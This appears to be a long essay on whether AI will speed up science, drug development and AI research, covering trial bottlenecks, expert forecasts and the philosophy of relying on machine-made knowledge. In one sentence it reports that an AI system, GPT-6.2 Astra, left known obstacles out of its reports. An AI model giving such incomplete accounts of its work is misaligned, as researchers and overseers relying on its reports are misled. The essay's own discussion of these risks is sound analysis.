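AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind described in 2021, is a longer test of what happens when AI lets researchers do one step, finding a protein's structure, with almost no work. Demis Hassabis has compared the achievement to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The figure is an estimate of the work needed to determine the structures by experiment, but nobody would have done that work for most of the proteins.

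Hall reports that advances in AI have not sped up drug discovery nearly as much as mathematics. But it is too early to conclude that AlphaFold has failed to speed up medicine. If a drug takes ten years to develop, one that scientists began designing with AlphaFold in 2021 would not reach patients until about 2031. For a fairer early test, researchers could follow proteins whose first available structure came from AlphaFold and compare them with similar proteins whose structures were already known, to see whether AlphaFold led to more experiments, drug candidates and successful early trials.

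### A drug programme of ten years

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, with three for thinking and design and seven for trials. If AI makes the thinking and design instantaneous, the programme still takes seven years. The table shows the effect of shortening the trials too.

| Change | Thinking and design | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 1 |
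| Instant thinking and design | 0 | 7 years | 7 years | 1.4 |
| Trials twice as fast, design unchanged | 3 years | 3.5 years | 6.5 years | 1.5 |
| Instant design and trials twice as fast | 0 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 2.9 |
| Instant design and trials seven times as fast | 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 |

Halving the duration of the trials would save more time than using AI to make design instantaneous. Speeding up the whole programme tenfold would require both instantaneous design and trials that last only a year. This is a simple case of the bottlenecks in Benjamin Jones's model, except that here money saved on design cannot be spent on speeding up the trials.

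The answer is quite different for a typical laboratory project. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, use this formula:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments, including 3 months of biological waiting that nothing can shorten. They assume that advanced AI makes cognitive work 100 times as fast and the other experimental work 25 times as fast:

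24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

The project becomes ten times as fast, and almost all of the remaining time is biological waiting. Without faster experiments, the same AI would make it only three times as fast. The result also depends on the assumption that only three of the twelve experimental months cannot be shortened. If nine could not be shortened, the project would take about 9.4 months and be 3.8 times as fast.

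Hebenstreit and colleagues took the factors of 100 and 25 from reports of successful automation of particular tasks, so they are possibilities, not averages. Eight senior biomedical researchers checked the estimates against their own projects. Seven thought the factor for carrying out experiments was too high, and seven thought the same about generating hypotheses. All eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit. The group is very small, and people who have spent years on a task may underestimate how much a machine could change it. But they know about delays that a short list of tasks can easily leave out. For example, one pointed out that an experiment designed to measure an effect after three months takes at least three months.

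In the researchers' own projects, cognitive work took 73 per cent of the time on average. But this category includes ethics approval and publication, where researchers spend much of the time waiting for other people. Faster thinking would not shorten those waits unless the institutions changed too.

Papers and early discoveries could therefore speed up much more than new treatments. The compressed century forecast covers medicine as well as biology, so it depends heavily on how fast clinical trials can run.

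### How research might get around slow experiments

The ten-year example assumes that AI changes only how long each stage takes. AI could also reduce the number of trials that fail by choosing better candidates at the start. Suppose one candidate drug in ten succeeds, and AI raises this to three in ten. The same number of trials would then produce three times as many drugs, although each drug would still take seven years.

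Better drugs could also need smaller trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because many drugs work only slightly, so it takes a great deal of evidence to tell whether they work at all. A standard approximation for comparing two equal groups shows why:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, δ is the average difference the drug makes, and σ is how much patients normally vary. A trial of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. The trial needs about 256 patients per group if the drug's effect is a quarter of σ, but only 64 if the effect is twice as large. Recruiting 64 patients is much quicker, but a trial that measures five-year survival still has to follow them for five years, and a small trial may miss rare side effects.

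Choosing experiments carefully reduces the number needed in the laboratory too. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a system that found good conditions for an enzyme test after trying only 7 per cent of the possible combinations. A good human scientist would not have tried every combination either, so the saving over one is probably smaller than that figure suggests.

Relying heavily on AI's choices is also risky. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) warns that every project on a list may look plausible yet share the same mistaken assumption. He recommends keeping some laboratory time for experiments that could overturn it. The comment on Blekhman's essay suggests that laboratories check the rankings by testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones to see whether the top group succeeds more often.

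#### Many experiments at once

Running more trials in parallel can increase progress per year, even though each trial takes just as long. If drug companies ran ten times as many equally good programmes at once, they would eventually produce ten times as many drugs a year. The first of the extra drugs would still take seven years to arrive, even if designing them took no time. This fits Amodei's view that a very large amount of progress in a decade is more plausible than a century of progress in one year.

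However, parallel trials cannot replace successive ones when researchers need the result of one trial to know which drug to design next. A century has room for ten successive ten-year programmes, but a decade has room for only one seven-year trial and the start of another. Running a hundred trials at once would also require far more patients, and Blekhman notes that recruiting people for a single clinical study can already take years.

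Earlier evidence can replace some of those rounds if it predicts the final result well. A blood test that reliably showed within weeks whether a drug was working would let researchers try several versions in a year. Such tests exist for some diseases, but researchers have to establish that a change in the blood means patients will live longer or feel better, which may itself require long trials.

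#### Simulation instead of experiment

AI would help much more if it could simulate the body well enough to make some experiments unnecessary. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave this possibility out of their estimates. DeBardeleben expects simulations to rule out many poor candidates before they reach a laboratory, but he points out that measurements are needed to show where a simulation is accurate, and reasoning cannot replace measurements that nobody has made.

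The need for experiments could fall over time. Chemists might need many to build a good simulation, then very few for each new molecule. The reduction would be largest where new cases closely resemble those already tested, and smallest for a new kind of treatment or an unfamiliar side effect, where an inaccurate simulation could also do the most harm.

#### Faster laboratories and shorter queues

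Robots can speed up physical work, but mainly in standardised experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that today's automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry. Work with animals is much harder, and the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help less in research that depends on unique observations, fieldwork or large facilities such as particle accelerators.

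Ordinary reorganisation can sometimes make experiments much faster. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the platform's six parts is AI for drug design. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman attributes the speed to the rebuilt laboratory, not to AI. That is largely right, but cheap drug designs also gave Capable a reason to build a laboratory that could test them quickly. If other companies respond in the same way, today's bottlenecks will be a poor guide to how long experiments take in ten years.

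Some delays have little to do with experiments or intelligence. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average waits of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend only about six hours on each round. Blekhman adds that a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months. A funding agency that decided in four weeks could save many projects most of a year without using any AI.

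## What experts and forecasters expect

Forecasting surveys ask people to weigh all the evidence and give a numerical estimate. In the three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. Few of the questions are directly about the speed of science, and most are about something easier to measure, such as a test score or the share of papers that mention AI.

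### Mathematics, papers and drugs

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about AI in science.

| Question | Median expert | How far answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030? | 20% | A quarter of experts said 10% or less, and a quarter said 50% or more |
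| How likely is this by 2040? | 60% | The middle half of experts ranged from 30% to 81% |
| What share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine will be "AI-engaged" in 2030? | About 30% | The middle half of experts ranged from 15% to 50%; the public said 21% |
| What share of sales of recently approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040? | 25% | Superforecasters said 45%; the public said 15% |

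The median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027. People with higher forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. One expert with a low forecast cited the president of the Clay Institute, who thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of them. Fourteen months after the survey closed, mathematicians confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude.

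Events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten, so this proof alone does not show that the experts judged badly. Some of them also gave low estimates because they thought the Clay Institute's two-year wait before awarding a prize made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible, regardless of AI's ability. Respondents also disagreed about how much help counts as "substantial".

The question about papers has a similar problem. Researchers would identify AI-engaged papers from their abstracts, and some respondents gave low answers because they expected AI to become too ordinary to mention. A low forecast could therefore come from someone who expected nearly every scientist to use AI. The median answer still implies a tenfold rise from 3 per cent in 2022, but scientists could use AI much more widely without making discoveries any faster.

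The superforecasters were unusually optimistic about drugs. Some respondents with high forecasts pointed to the good record of AI-discovered drugs in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety. Others replied that this advantage had disappeared in Phase II, where researchers begin to test whether a drug works. But a forecast of market share doesn't measure how fast medicine will advance. AI-discovered drugs could take a quarter of sales even if companies brought out no more new drugs than before.

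### How fast AI research might go

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results of a later LEAP survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The survey focused on the claim that AI could speed up its own development. For one question, respondents predicted how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

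The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. However, the set had only 15 problems, according to a note below the institute's article. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no AI system had solved before. The forecast was still far too low, but the jump in the score exaggerates the improvement in ability. Forecasts also varied widely around the median, with a quarter of superforecasters expecting at least 60 per cent by 2030.

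Experts and superforecasters also predicted entry-level hiring at the 15 largest technology companies, which bears on how research might be organised. People with up to one year of experience make up about 7 per cent of new hires there, down from 15 per cent in 2019 and 2023. For 2040, the median expert expected 7.8 per cent and the median superforecaster 10 per cent. Some respondents blamed the fall on AI and others on the wider economy. If AI is the cause, it is reducing training places at these companies, as it may be doing in science.

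A small pilot survey by METR (2025) and the institute asked more directly about speed. Eight experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that AI progress would be three times as fast by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8 per cent. METR later estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had almost doubled, but that estimate is very uncertain and covers only one company, so it does not refute either group. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the plausible range at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

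#### The September 2026 paper

The most prominent forecast of automated AI research appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors, who wrote in a personal capacity, include modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), they state that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI could automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

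Such extrapolations depend heavily on the starting point. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 131 days from October 2026 to mid-2028, it would grow about 25-fold. For OpenAI's models at an 80 per cent success rate, that growth would turn the almost nine hours extrapolated from METR's tests into more than five weeks of full-time work, and the 16 minutes Naam estimated from everyday research into less than one working day.

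The paper also considers what might follow full automation. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that in some models, AI progress would become ten times as fast within a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) notes that this assumes nothing blocks the process. The obstacles the paper lists include training time, which is three months or more for a large model. Making a year's progress in five weeks would therefore require much shorter training runs, or large improvements that do not need a new model.

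#### A company's goal and some personal forecasts

Qubit also reports that OpenAI wants to create a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal has no stated probability, and a company can have good reasons to announce a goal it will probably miss, such as attracting staff and investors. OpenAI may also judge for itself whether it has succeeded, as it did with its "automated research intern". The goal is not independent support for the paper's date of mid-2028, because OpenAI's chief scientist helped write the paper.

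In May 2026, *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. By this Clark means an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. He described this as a conclusion he reached reluctantly from public information.

Some forecasts changed a great deal when METR published its report on Anthropic in November. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, moved his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027, he writes in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. He and his colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and argues that people who changed their minds so much should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already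 reported similar things.

A three-year change after one report about one company suggests that these dates rest on little evidence. Other people may not change their minds at all. *When AI Builds AI*, the record of a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no agreement on whether automation would make AI progress accelerate or level off. It warned that new data might not settle the matter. For example, someone who expects a bottleneck late in automation has no reason to abandon that belief because of rapid progress before that point.

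### What might follow machines that do everything

In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the project AI Impacts asked AI researchers how "high-level machine intelligence" would affect technology in general. AI Impacts defines this as AI that can accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave an 80 per cent chance that such AI would dramatically speed up global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten, within 30 years of its arrival.

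Benjamin Jones uses the same factor to define transformative AI, but the forecast is weaker than it sounds. It applies only if such machines arrive, and an acceleration as late as the 29th year would fulfill it. The survey also didn't define "technological improvement", so some respondents might have thought of computer chips and others of medicine. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of how long clinical trials or new factories take.

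AI Impacts also asked about a faster scenario, based on the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2016, 51 per cent of respondents gave this argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct, and in 2022 54 per cent did. In the latest edition, conducted in 2023, the figure was 53 per cent, according to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. That survey took place before research agents were in wide use, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

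Between the survey's last two editions, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Their view of what would happen after that barely changed, so they seem to have learned something about when such machines might arrive but almost nothing about how much they would speed up science.

### When a small change of wording matters

The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The date for an even chance was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may picture separate tasks when asked about tasks, and whole jobs with all their responsibilities when asked about occupations. Surveys about research could well produce the same gap. A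 scientist might expect AI to do every step of the yeast project soon, yet give a much later date for AI to replace biologists.

The wording of the LEAP question that came closest to the pace of science caused a different problem. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes its "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI collapses years of research into days and weeks. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would later choose this scenario as the best description of events, and they answered 23 per cent. That figure is easily misread as the probability that the scenario will come true.

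*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* explains why a predicted share of votes is different from a probability. A forecaster who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as one who is 99 per cent sure. For rapid progress, the predicted share and the probability could be far apart. Someone who gives it a one in five chance might still predict almost no votes for it, because they think it probably won't happen. The 23 per cent figure therefore shows that the experts expected disagreement within the panel, but not how likely they thought rapid progress was.

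### Records and interests of the forecasters

Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress on three tests older than LiveCodeBench Pro, according to a September 2025 paper from the Forecasting Research Institute. Those tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The panel has since raised its expectations. In April and May 2026, its experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

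People who expect rapid progress have done better on some tests. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, underestimated AI companies' revenue, and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of these participants expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and that most of those with professional or academic experience in AI had five years of it or less.

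Their success is some reason to take their other forecasts seriously, but extending a trend line predicts next year's benchmark score fairly well. A forecast of automated research in 2028 depends on whether the trend continues, whether benchmarks reflect real research, and whether the remaining tasks delay automation. A good record on the first question is weak evidence of accuracy on the other two.

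Many forecasters also have something to gain. Wladawsky-Berger quotes *The Economist*'s remark that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". Pachocki and Clark work for companies whose value depends partly on what investors expect AI to do. However, their paper asks governments to put auditors inside such companies and consider a speed limit on new capabilities, which would be unlikely to help sell their products. Researchers who warn about AI have interests too, because their work attracts more attention if the danger is close. The 98 per cent of surveyed scientists who expect faster discovery all used ChatGPT and had chosen to join OpenAI's programme.

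LEAP is useful partly because it includes many people with no stake in a particular answer, but they still disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. If the median forecast is 20 per cent, therefore, hardly any of the experts may believe that figure.

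### From capable AI to scientific results

Even an accurate forecast of what AI can do would not be enough to predict how much science gets done. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that they grow faster than they are put to use. He was discussing a technology that has to spread from city to city under different regulations, but trials and approval delay new drugs in a similar way.

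Growth models are an attempt to fill this gap with equations. Forecasters could fill it by predicting outcomes, such as the number of new drugs regulators will approve in 2035 or the survival rate for a particular cancer in 2040. They could make each forecast twice, once assuming that AI systems can run whole research projects by 2030 and once assuming they cannot. The difference between the two answers would show how much faster they expect autonomous research to be.

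## Arguments about understanding and dependence on machine-made knowledge

Forecasts of faster science usually assume that people will be able to use whatever AI discovers. Whether they can will depend on which kinds of dependence on AI they accept. A doctor who prescribes a drug because an AI system reports that it works takes the result on trust. Engineers who can run a machine that AI designed, but cannot repair or adapt it, depend on AI even if they have tested the machine thoroughly. Scientists might also lose the skill to do research themselves, and everyone might depend on the few organisations that own the best research agents. Tool-aided research already involves some of each kind of dependence, but autonomous research would not increase them all equally.

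### Taking results on trust

Scientists took one another's results on trust long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) described cases where person B believes something because B has good reasons to think that person A has good reasons to believe it. B may be unable to repeat A's research, judge A's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig argued that B's belief can still be rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational. He also concluded that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, since an amateur who insists on it will usually end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than the expert's.

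Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors about short-lived "charmed" particles. The physicists and their colleagues spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and another 50 collecting data. Five regional groups then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 usable events. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a particular number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Hardwig saw two ways to describe such cases. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the community and not to any single member.

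*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that relying on an AI system is different from relying on human colleagues. When scientists rely on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the result, and others can question that person, disagree and hold them accountable. If no person understands an AI system's output, that leaves a gap in the community's understanding. Hardwig's account gives this argument some support, because he held that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the particle experiment, each physicist relied on 98 colleagues and nobody understood the whole, but each part had people who understood it.

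However, having evidence that a result is true is different from understanding why it is true. A chain of trust requires only the evidence, which people can often obtain themselves. Physicists can calculate the sensitivity of an AI-designed gravitational-wave detector, and mathematicians can check a proof in Lean, so they can have good grounds for believing a result they cannot explain. The difference between human and machine colleagues matters most where there is no such test, as when an agent reads thousands of papers and reports that, on balance, they support one explanation of an extinction over another.

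The same paper cites a contrary view from Ortmann, who argues that established reliability is enough to justify relying on AI. This standard works well for routine tasks, such as identifying a type of cell that the system has identified correctly thousands of times. But a good record is evidence only about similar questions, and research often moves on to different ones. People can ask a human expert or an AI system whether a new case is unusual, but the AI system's answer may be misleading, as when GPT-6.2 Astra left known obstacles out of its reports. Human experts mislead people too, but they risk their reputations. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* points out that current AI systems have no reputation at stake, although their developers can be held to account.

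A more relaxed view is that science has never needed every source to be trustworthy. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes AI as one more member of a network of people and instruments that check one another. The network only has to catch enough errors, because later checks can find what earlier ones missed.

Additional reviewers catch more errors only if they miss different ones. Suppose two reviewers each miss one serious error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, one in ten still gets through. An autonomous laboratory that used one model to do the research and review it could therefore add many checks without catching many more errors.

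Human reviewers would make the checks more varied. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that almost all the systems it surveys still require a person to approve the work at some point, for example before a laboratory experiment. But it warns that a human check is limited by what the reviewer can see, which may be only a polished report.

### Control without understanding

People may verify a result without understanding it. Evans and Duede argue in *After science* that human control of nature is beginning to outpace understanding of it, and in some cases seems possible with no understanding at all. In the past, they write, curiosity led people to seek understanding, which often also brought control. They fear that control without understanding could weaken the curiosity that leads scientists to new questions.

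Assessing this claim requires a definition of understanding. The most widely discussed one in this debate comes from the Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) gives its current wording, which says that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation that fits the evidence, is consistent and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as many tiny moving particles can tell that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls harder and more often.

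By this test, the physicists do not understand the AI-designed detectors, because they can calculate what the designs do but cannot anticipate it. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) applies the test to an imaginary AI discovery, the best battery material yet found. The material could transform the industry, but chemists would not understand it unless they could use its underlying principles elsewhere without a computer.

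De Regt and colleagues say that a theory that passes the test is intelligible, but that one that fails may be intelligible too. The test suits physics, where theories are mathematical, better than fields such as psychology. Intelligibility also depends on scientists' skills and background knowledge, so a theory that baffles one generation may be intelligible to the next.

Control without understanding also predates AI. Physicists use quantum mechanics successfully while still disagreeing about how to interpret it. In 1953, Enrico Fermi and three colleagues used an early computer to simulate a chain of masses joined by springs. They expected the energy to end up evenly spread along the chain, but it spread out and then came back. Georgescu's *Science Needs Scientists* recounts how this unexplained result increased curiosity and stimulated research that led to the discovery of solitons, waves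 that travel without losing their shape.

In a more recent example from Krenn and Champion, Krenn and his colleagues found a new way to entangle photons in 2017 by studying a computer's solution, although understanding such a solution usually took weeks. They then built Theseus, a program that represents experiments as simple graphs so that physicists can usually see at once why a design works. Theseus helped them recognise the structure behind one solution, which they applied to more complex quantum systems. How much people understand therefore depends partly on whether developers design AI to produce results people can follow.

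Evans and Duede's claim is about the balance between control and understanding, so a few successes do not refute it. Suppose agents produce 100 unexplained results a year in a field whose specialists can explain 20. The backlog would grow by 80 a year, even if people could explain any one of those results given enough time. Tool-aided research also produces such a backlog, but a scientist must direct each project and judge its result, which limits the backlog's growth in a way that autonomous research would not.

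#### Thinking one understands

Scientists might also fail to notice what they do not understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three mistakes that AI tools could encourage:

- Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, for instance because a model predicts it accurately.
- They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools.
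- They may think a tool is neutral, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

Experiments provide evidence of the first mistake. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well said they understood it better themselves, though they had no basis for this. People also overestimate their own knowledge after searching the internet, and students do so after answering test questions with AI help. Most of this research concerns the public or students, so it is weaker evidence about specialists. Messeri and Crockett expect less risk when scientists use AI to save time on work they could do themselves, such as writing code.

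The second mistake is consistent with Hao and colleagues' finding that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics. A team that adopts another group's tool may not know about the dozens or hundreds of decisions that went into building it. The tool can then seem like the best or only way to study a subject, particularly if it leads to many publications.

As AI becomes more autonomous, some of these illusions may weaken while others grow stronger. A scientist who has worked with an AI system for months may easily mistake its understanding for her own, but if an agent produces a result without her, she is more likely to know that she does not understand it. No mathematician claimed to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis just because Lean had accepted it. But the illusion of having explored every possibility could become much stronger, since people who no longer choose the questions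 have little reason to notice which ones nobody asks.

### Results that people cannot use or repair

The computational biologist Matthew Carter warns in *The Legibility Problem* that AI systems may express their findings in concepts that do not correspond to human ones, or in forms that suit other AI systems better than people. A discovery has to become a treatment, material or policy before it does any good, so laboratories, hospitals and regulators need to be able to work with it. Carter mainly fears that valuable results will go unused in a mass of AI output that no human institution can interpret or apply.

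The usual picture of such a future comes from a one-page story by the science fiction writer Chiang (2000), written as an editorial in a scientific journal. In the story, no human has submitted original research for 25 years. The leading scientists are "metahumans", genetically altered people who share findings through a direct link between brains. Ordinary scientists now interpret metahuman work. They decipher papers, take devices apart to learn the physics behind them, and try to work out the purpose of a giant collider from the particles it gives off, using a metahuman detector that they do not understand.

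The humans in the story can therefore use knowledge that they could not produce or repair. Some of them dismiss their own research as a waste of time, like studying how to smelt bronze when steel tools are available. The narrator replies that the research still adds to human knowledge, and that humans may notice uses that would not occur to metahumans. Humans might, for example, look for a treatment that lets adults gradually become metahuman, which metahumans have no reason to want.

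Krenn and Champion believe that science is about to enter such a world. 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a blog post about the story, calls its world "oddly familiar" even without machine learning, because human scientists already spend much of their time interpreting other people's work. But the story's metahumans have their own minds and culture and have largely stopped writing for ordinary people, whereas developers can train an AI system to explain its work and reject one that explains it badly.

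Carter offers a counter-example to his own worry. The diabetes drug metformin has helped millions of people for about 70 years, though he writes that scientists still do not fully understand how it works. He thinks AI discoveries may be different because metformin came from a long series of human steps, from herbal medicine and chemical purification to animal studies and clinical trials. But those steps gave doctors a great deal of evidence about what the drug does without revealing its full mechanism, and an AI-designed drug could in principle go through similar tests.

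#### A drug that nobody can explain

Suppose an autonomous system designs a drug for heart failure. It gives its reasons in full, but they involve thousands of interacting proteins, and no person can follow them. The drug passes every trial. In the largest, 3,000 patients take the drug and 3,000 take a placebo, and far fewer patients die in the drug group.

In this case, doctors can rely on the trial for evidence that the drug works. The trial compares death rates, and any statistician can check the analysis. A good rationale would add little to this evidence, because many drugs with a convincing rationale fail in trials. The lack of a rationale would matter when people had to answer questions the trials did not address.

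| Question | What people can do without the rationale |
|---|---|
| Does the drug help patients like those in the trials? | Answer it from the trial results |
| Does it have common side effects? | Answer it from the trial results |
| Does it have rare side effects? | Monitor large numbers of patients, without knowing which organs are most at risk |
| Is it safe for children, or with a new medicine? | Run another study, with little idea of what to expect |
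| Why has it stopped working for some patients? | Compare those patients with others and look for a pattern |
| How could chemists improve it? | Try variations, or ask the AI system again |

Rare side effects show what is at stake. If none of the 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true risk p could still be as high as the value that makes such luck only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3000 = 1 in 1,000

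If a million people then took the drug, as many as 1,000 of them could suffer liver failure. The same is true of any drug after a trial of that size. But if doctors knew that a drug acted on a protein also found in the liver, they could test patients' livers from the start. Without that knowledge, they might discover the harm only after many patients had become ill.

Decades of use have made up for much of the missing explanation of how metformin works. If AI produced hundreds of similarly unexplained drugs in a few years, none of them would have that record. Doctors would also have to guess how any two of them interact, and 100 drugs make 4,950 pairs.

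People can assess and use this drug without being able to follow its rationale, so Carter goes too far when he writes that discoveries "that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". His point about stranded discoveries is stronger. Someone had to choose this drug for an expensive trial. If the system had proposed 1,000 drugs and there had been money to test only ten, nobody could have used the rationales to choose among them. People would have had to rely on the system's own ranking, at least until the system had a record of successes and failures.

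In tool-aided research, a chemist would probably have chosen the protein to target. Even if she could not explain why the molecule worked so well, she would know what she had meant it to do and could start there if something went wrong. With autonomous research, people might not even know what the molecule was meant to do.

### Whether machines could teach what they find

In the drug example, no person can follow the rationale, though better teaching might change that. Krenn and colleagues adapt de Regt's criterion to machines. They propose that an AI system has gained scientific understanding if it can either recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context, or transfer its understanding to a human expert.

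In 2022 they had found no machine that understood in this sense, although they had asked dozens of scientists. The case for machine understanding is stronger now. By Alpöge's account, Claude used a known mathematical operation for a new purpose in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is at least close to meeting the first condition. Mathematicians then wrote guides to the proof with AI's help, which is some evidence that AI can help to meet the second.

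Krenn and colleagues also propose a test of understanding. An AI or human teacher explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations across various contexts, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. Krenn and Champion concede that this cannot be done on a large scale. The 2022 paper leaves open whether the explanation has to be true. This matters for people who depend on AI, because a teacher could give a neat but false explanation that students learn to apply in familiar cases, and it might fail in the unusual cases where they need it.

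To reduce the gap, Krenn and Champion suggest building a "Teacher AI" that explains other systems' discoveries. It would answer questions, draw diagrams, run simulations and set exercises to test what its students had learned. They think this may be more useful than examining an AI system's internal workings, since people do not learn from one another by examining each other's neurons. Carter proposes a "translation layer" between human and AI science, along with public archives for AI findings. An archive would also preserve a rationale that nobody could follow yet, so people could try again once they had better teachers.

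According to one argument, such teaching should always be possible. Walker, in *The Death Of The Scientist*, cites the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that if the universe can be explained at all, people can understand anything that a computer can. But people may not have time to understand everything they could in principle. At ten seconds a line, reading the original 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take about 24 working years, while the 76,000-line version would take about five weeks. Whether people can follow a discovery may therefore depend on how far someone can simplify it, and some true explanations may have no short version.

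Walker also gives a reason to keep looking for explanations. Astronomers added more and more circles to Ptolemy's Earth-centred model to make its predictions more accurate. She argues that they adopted Newton's theory because it explained more, not because it predicted better. It described falling objects and planetary motion with one idea, which people could then apply elsewhere. A civilisation satisfied with accurate predictions might have kept adding circles to Ptolemy's model.

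### Losing the skill to do research

Georgescu argues that scientists have to take part in research to understand its results, because what is intelligible to them depends on what they can do. If she is right, people who had never designed an experiment might not fully grasp even a very good explanation of one from an AI system. Losing the skill to do research would then also make results harder to understand and check.

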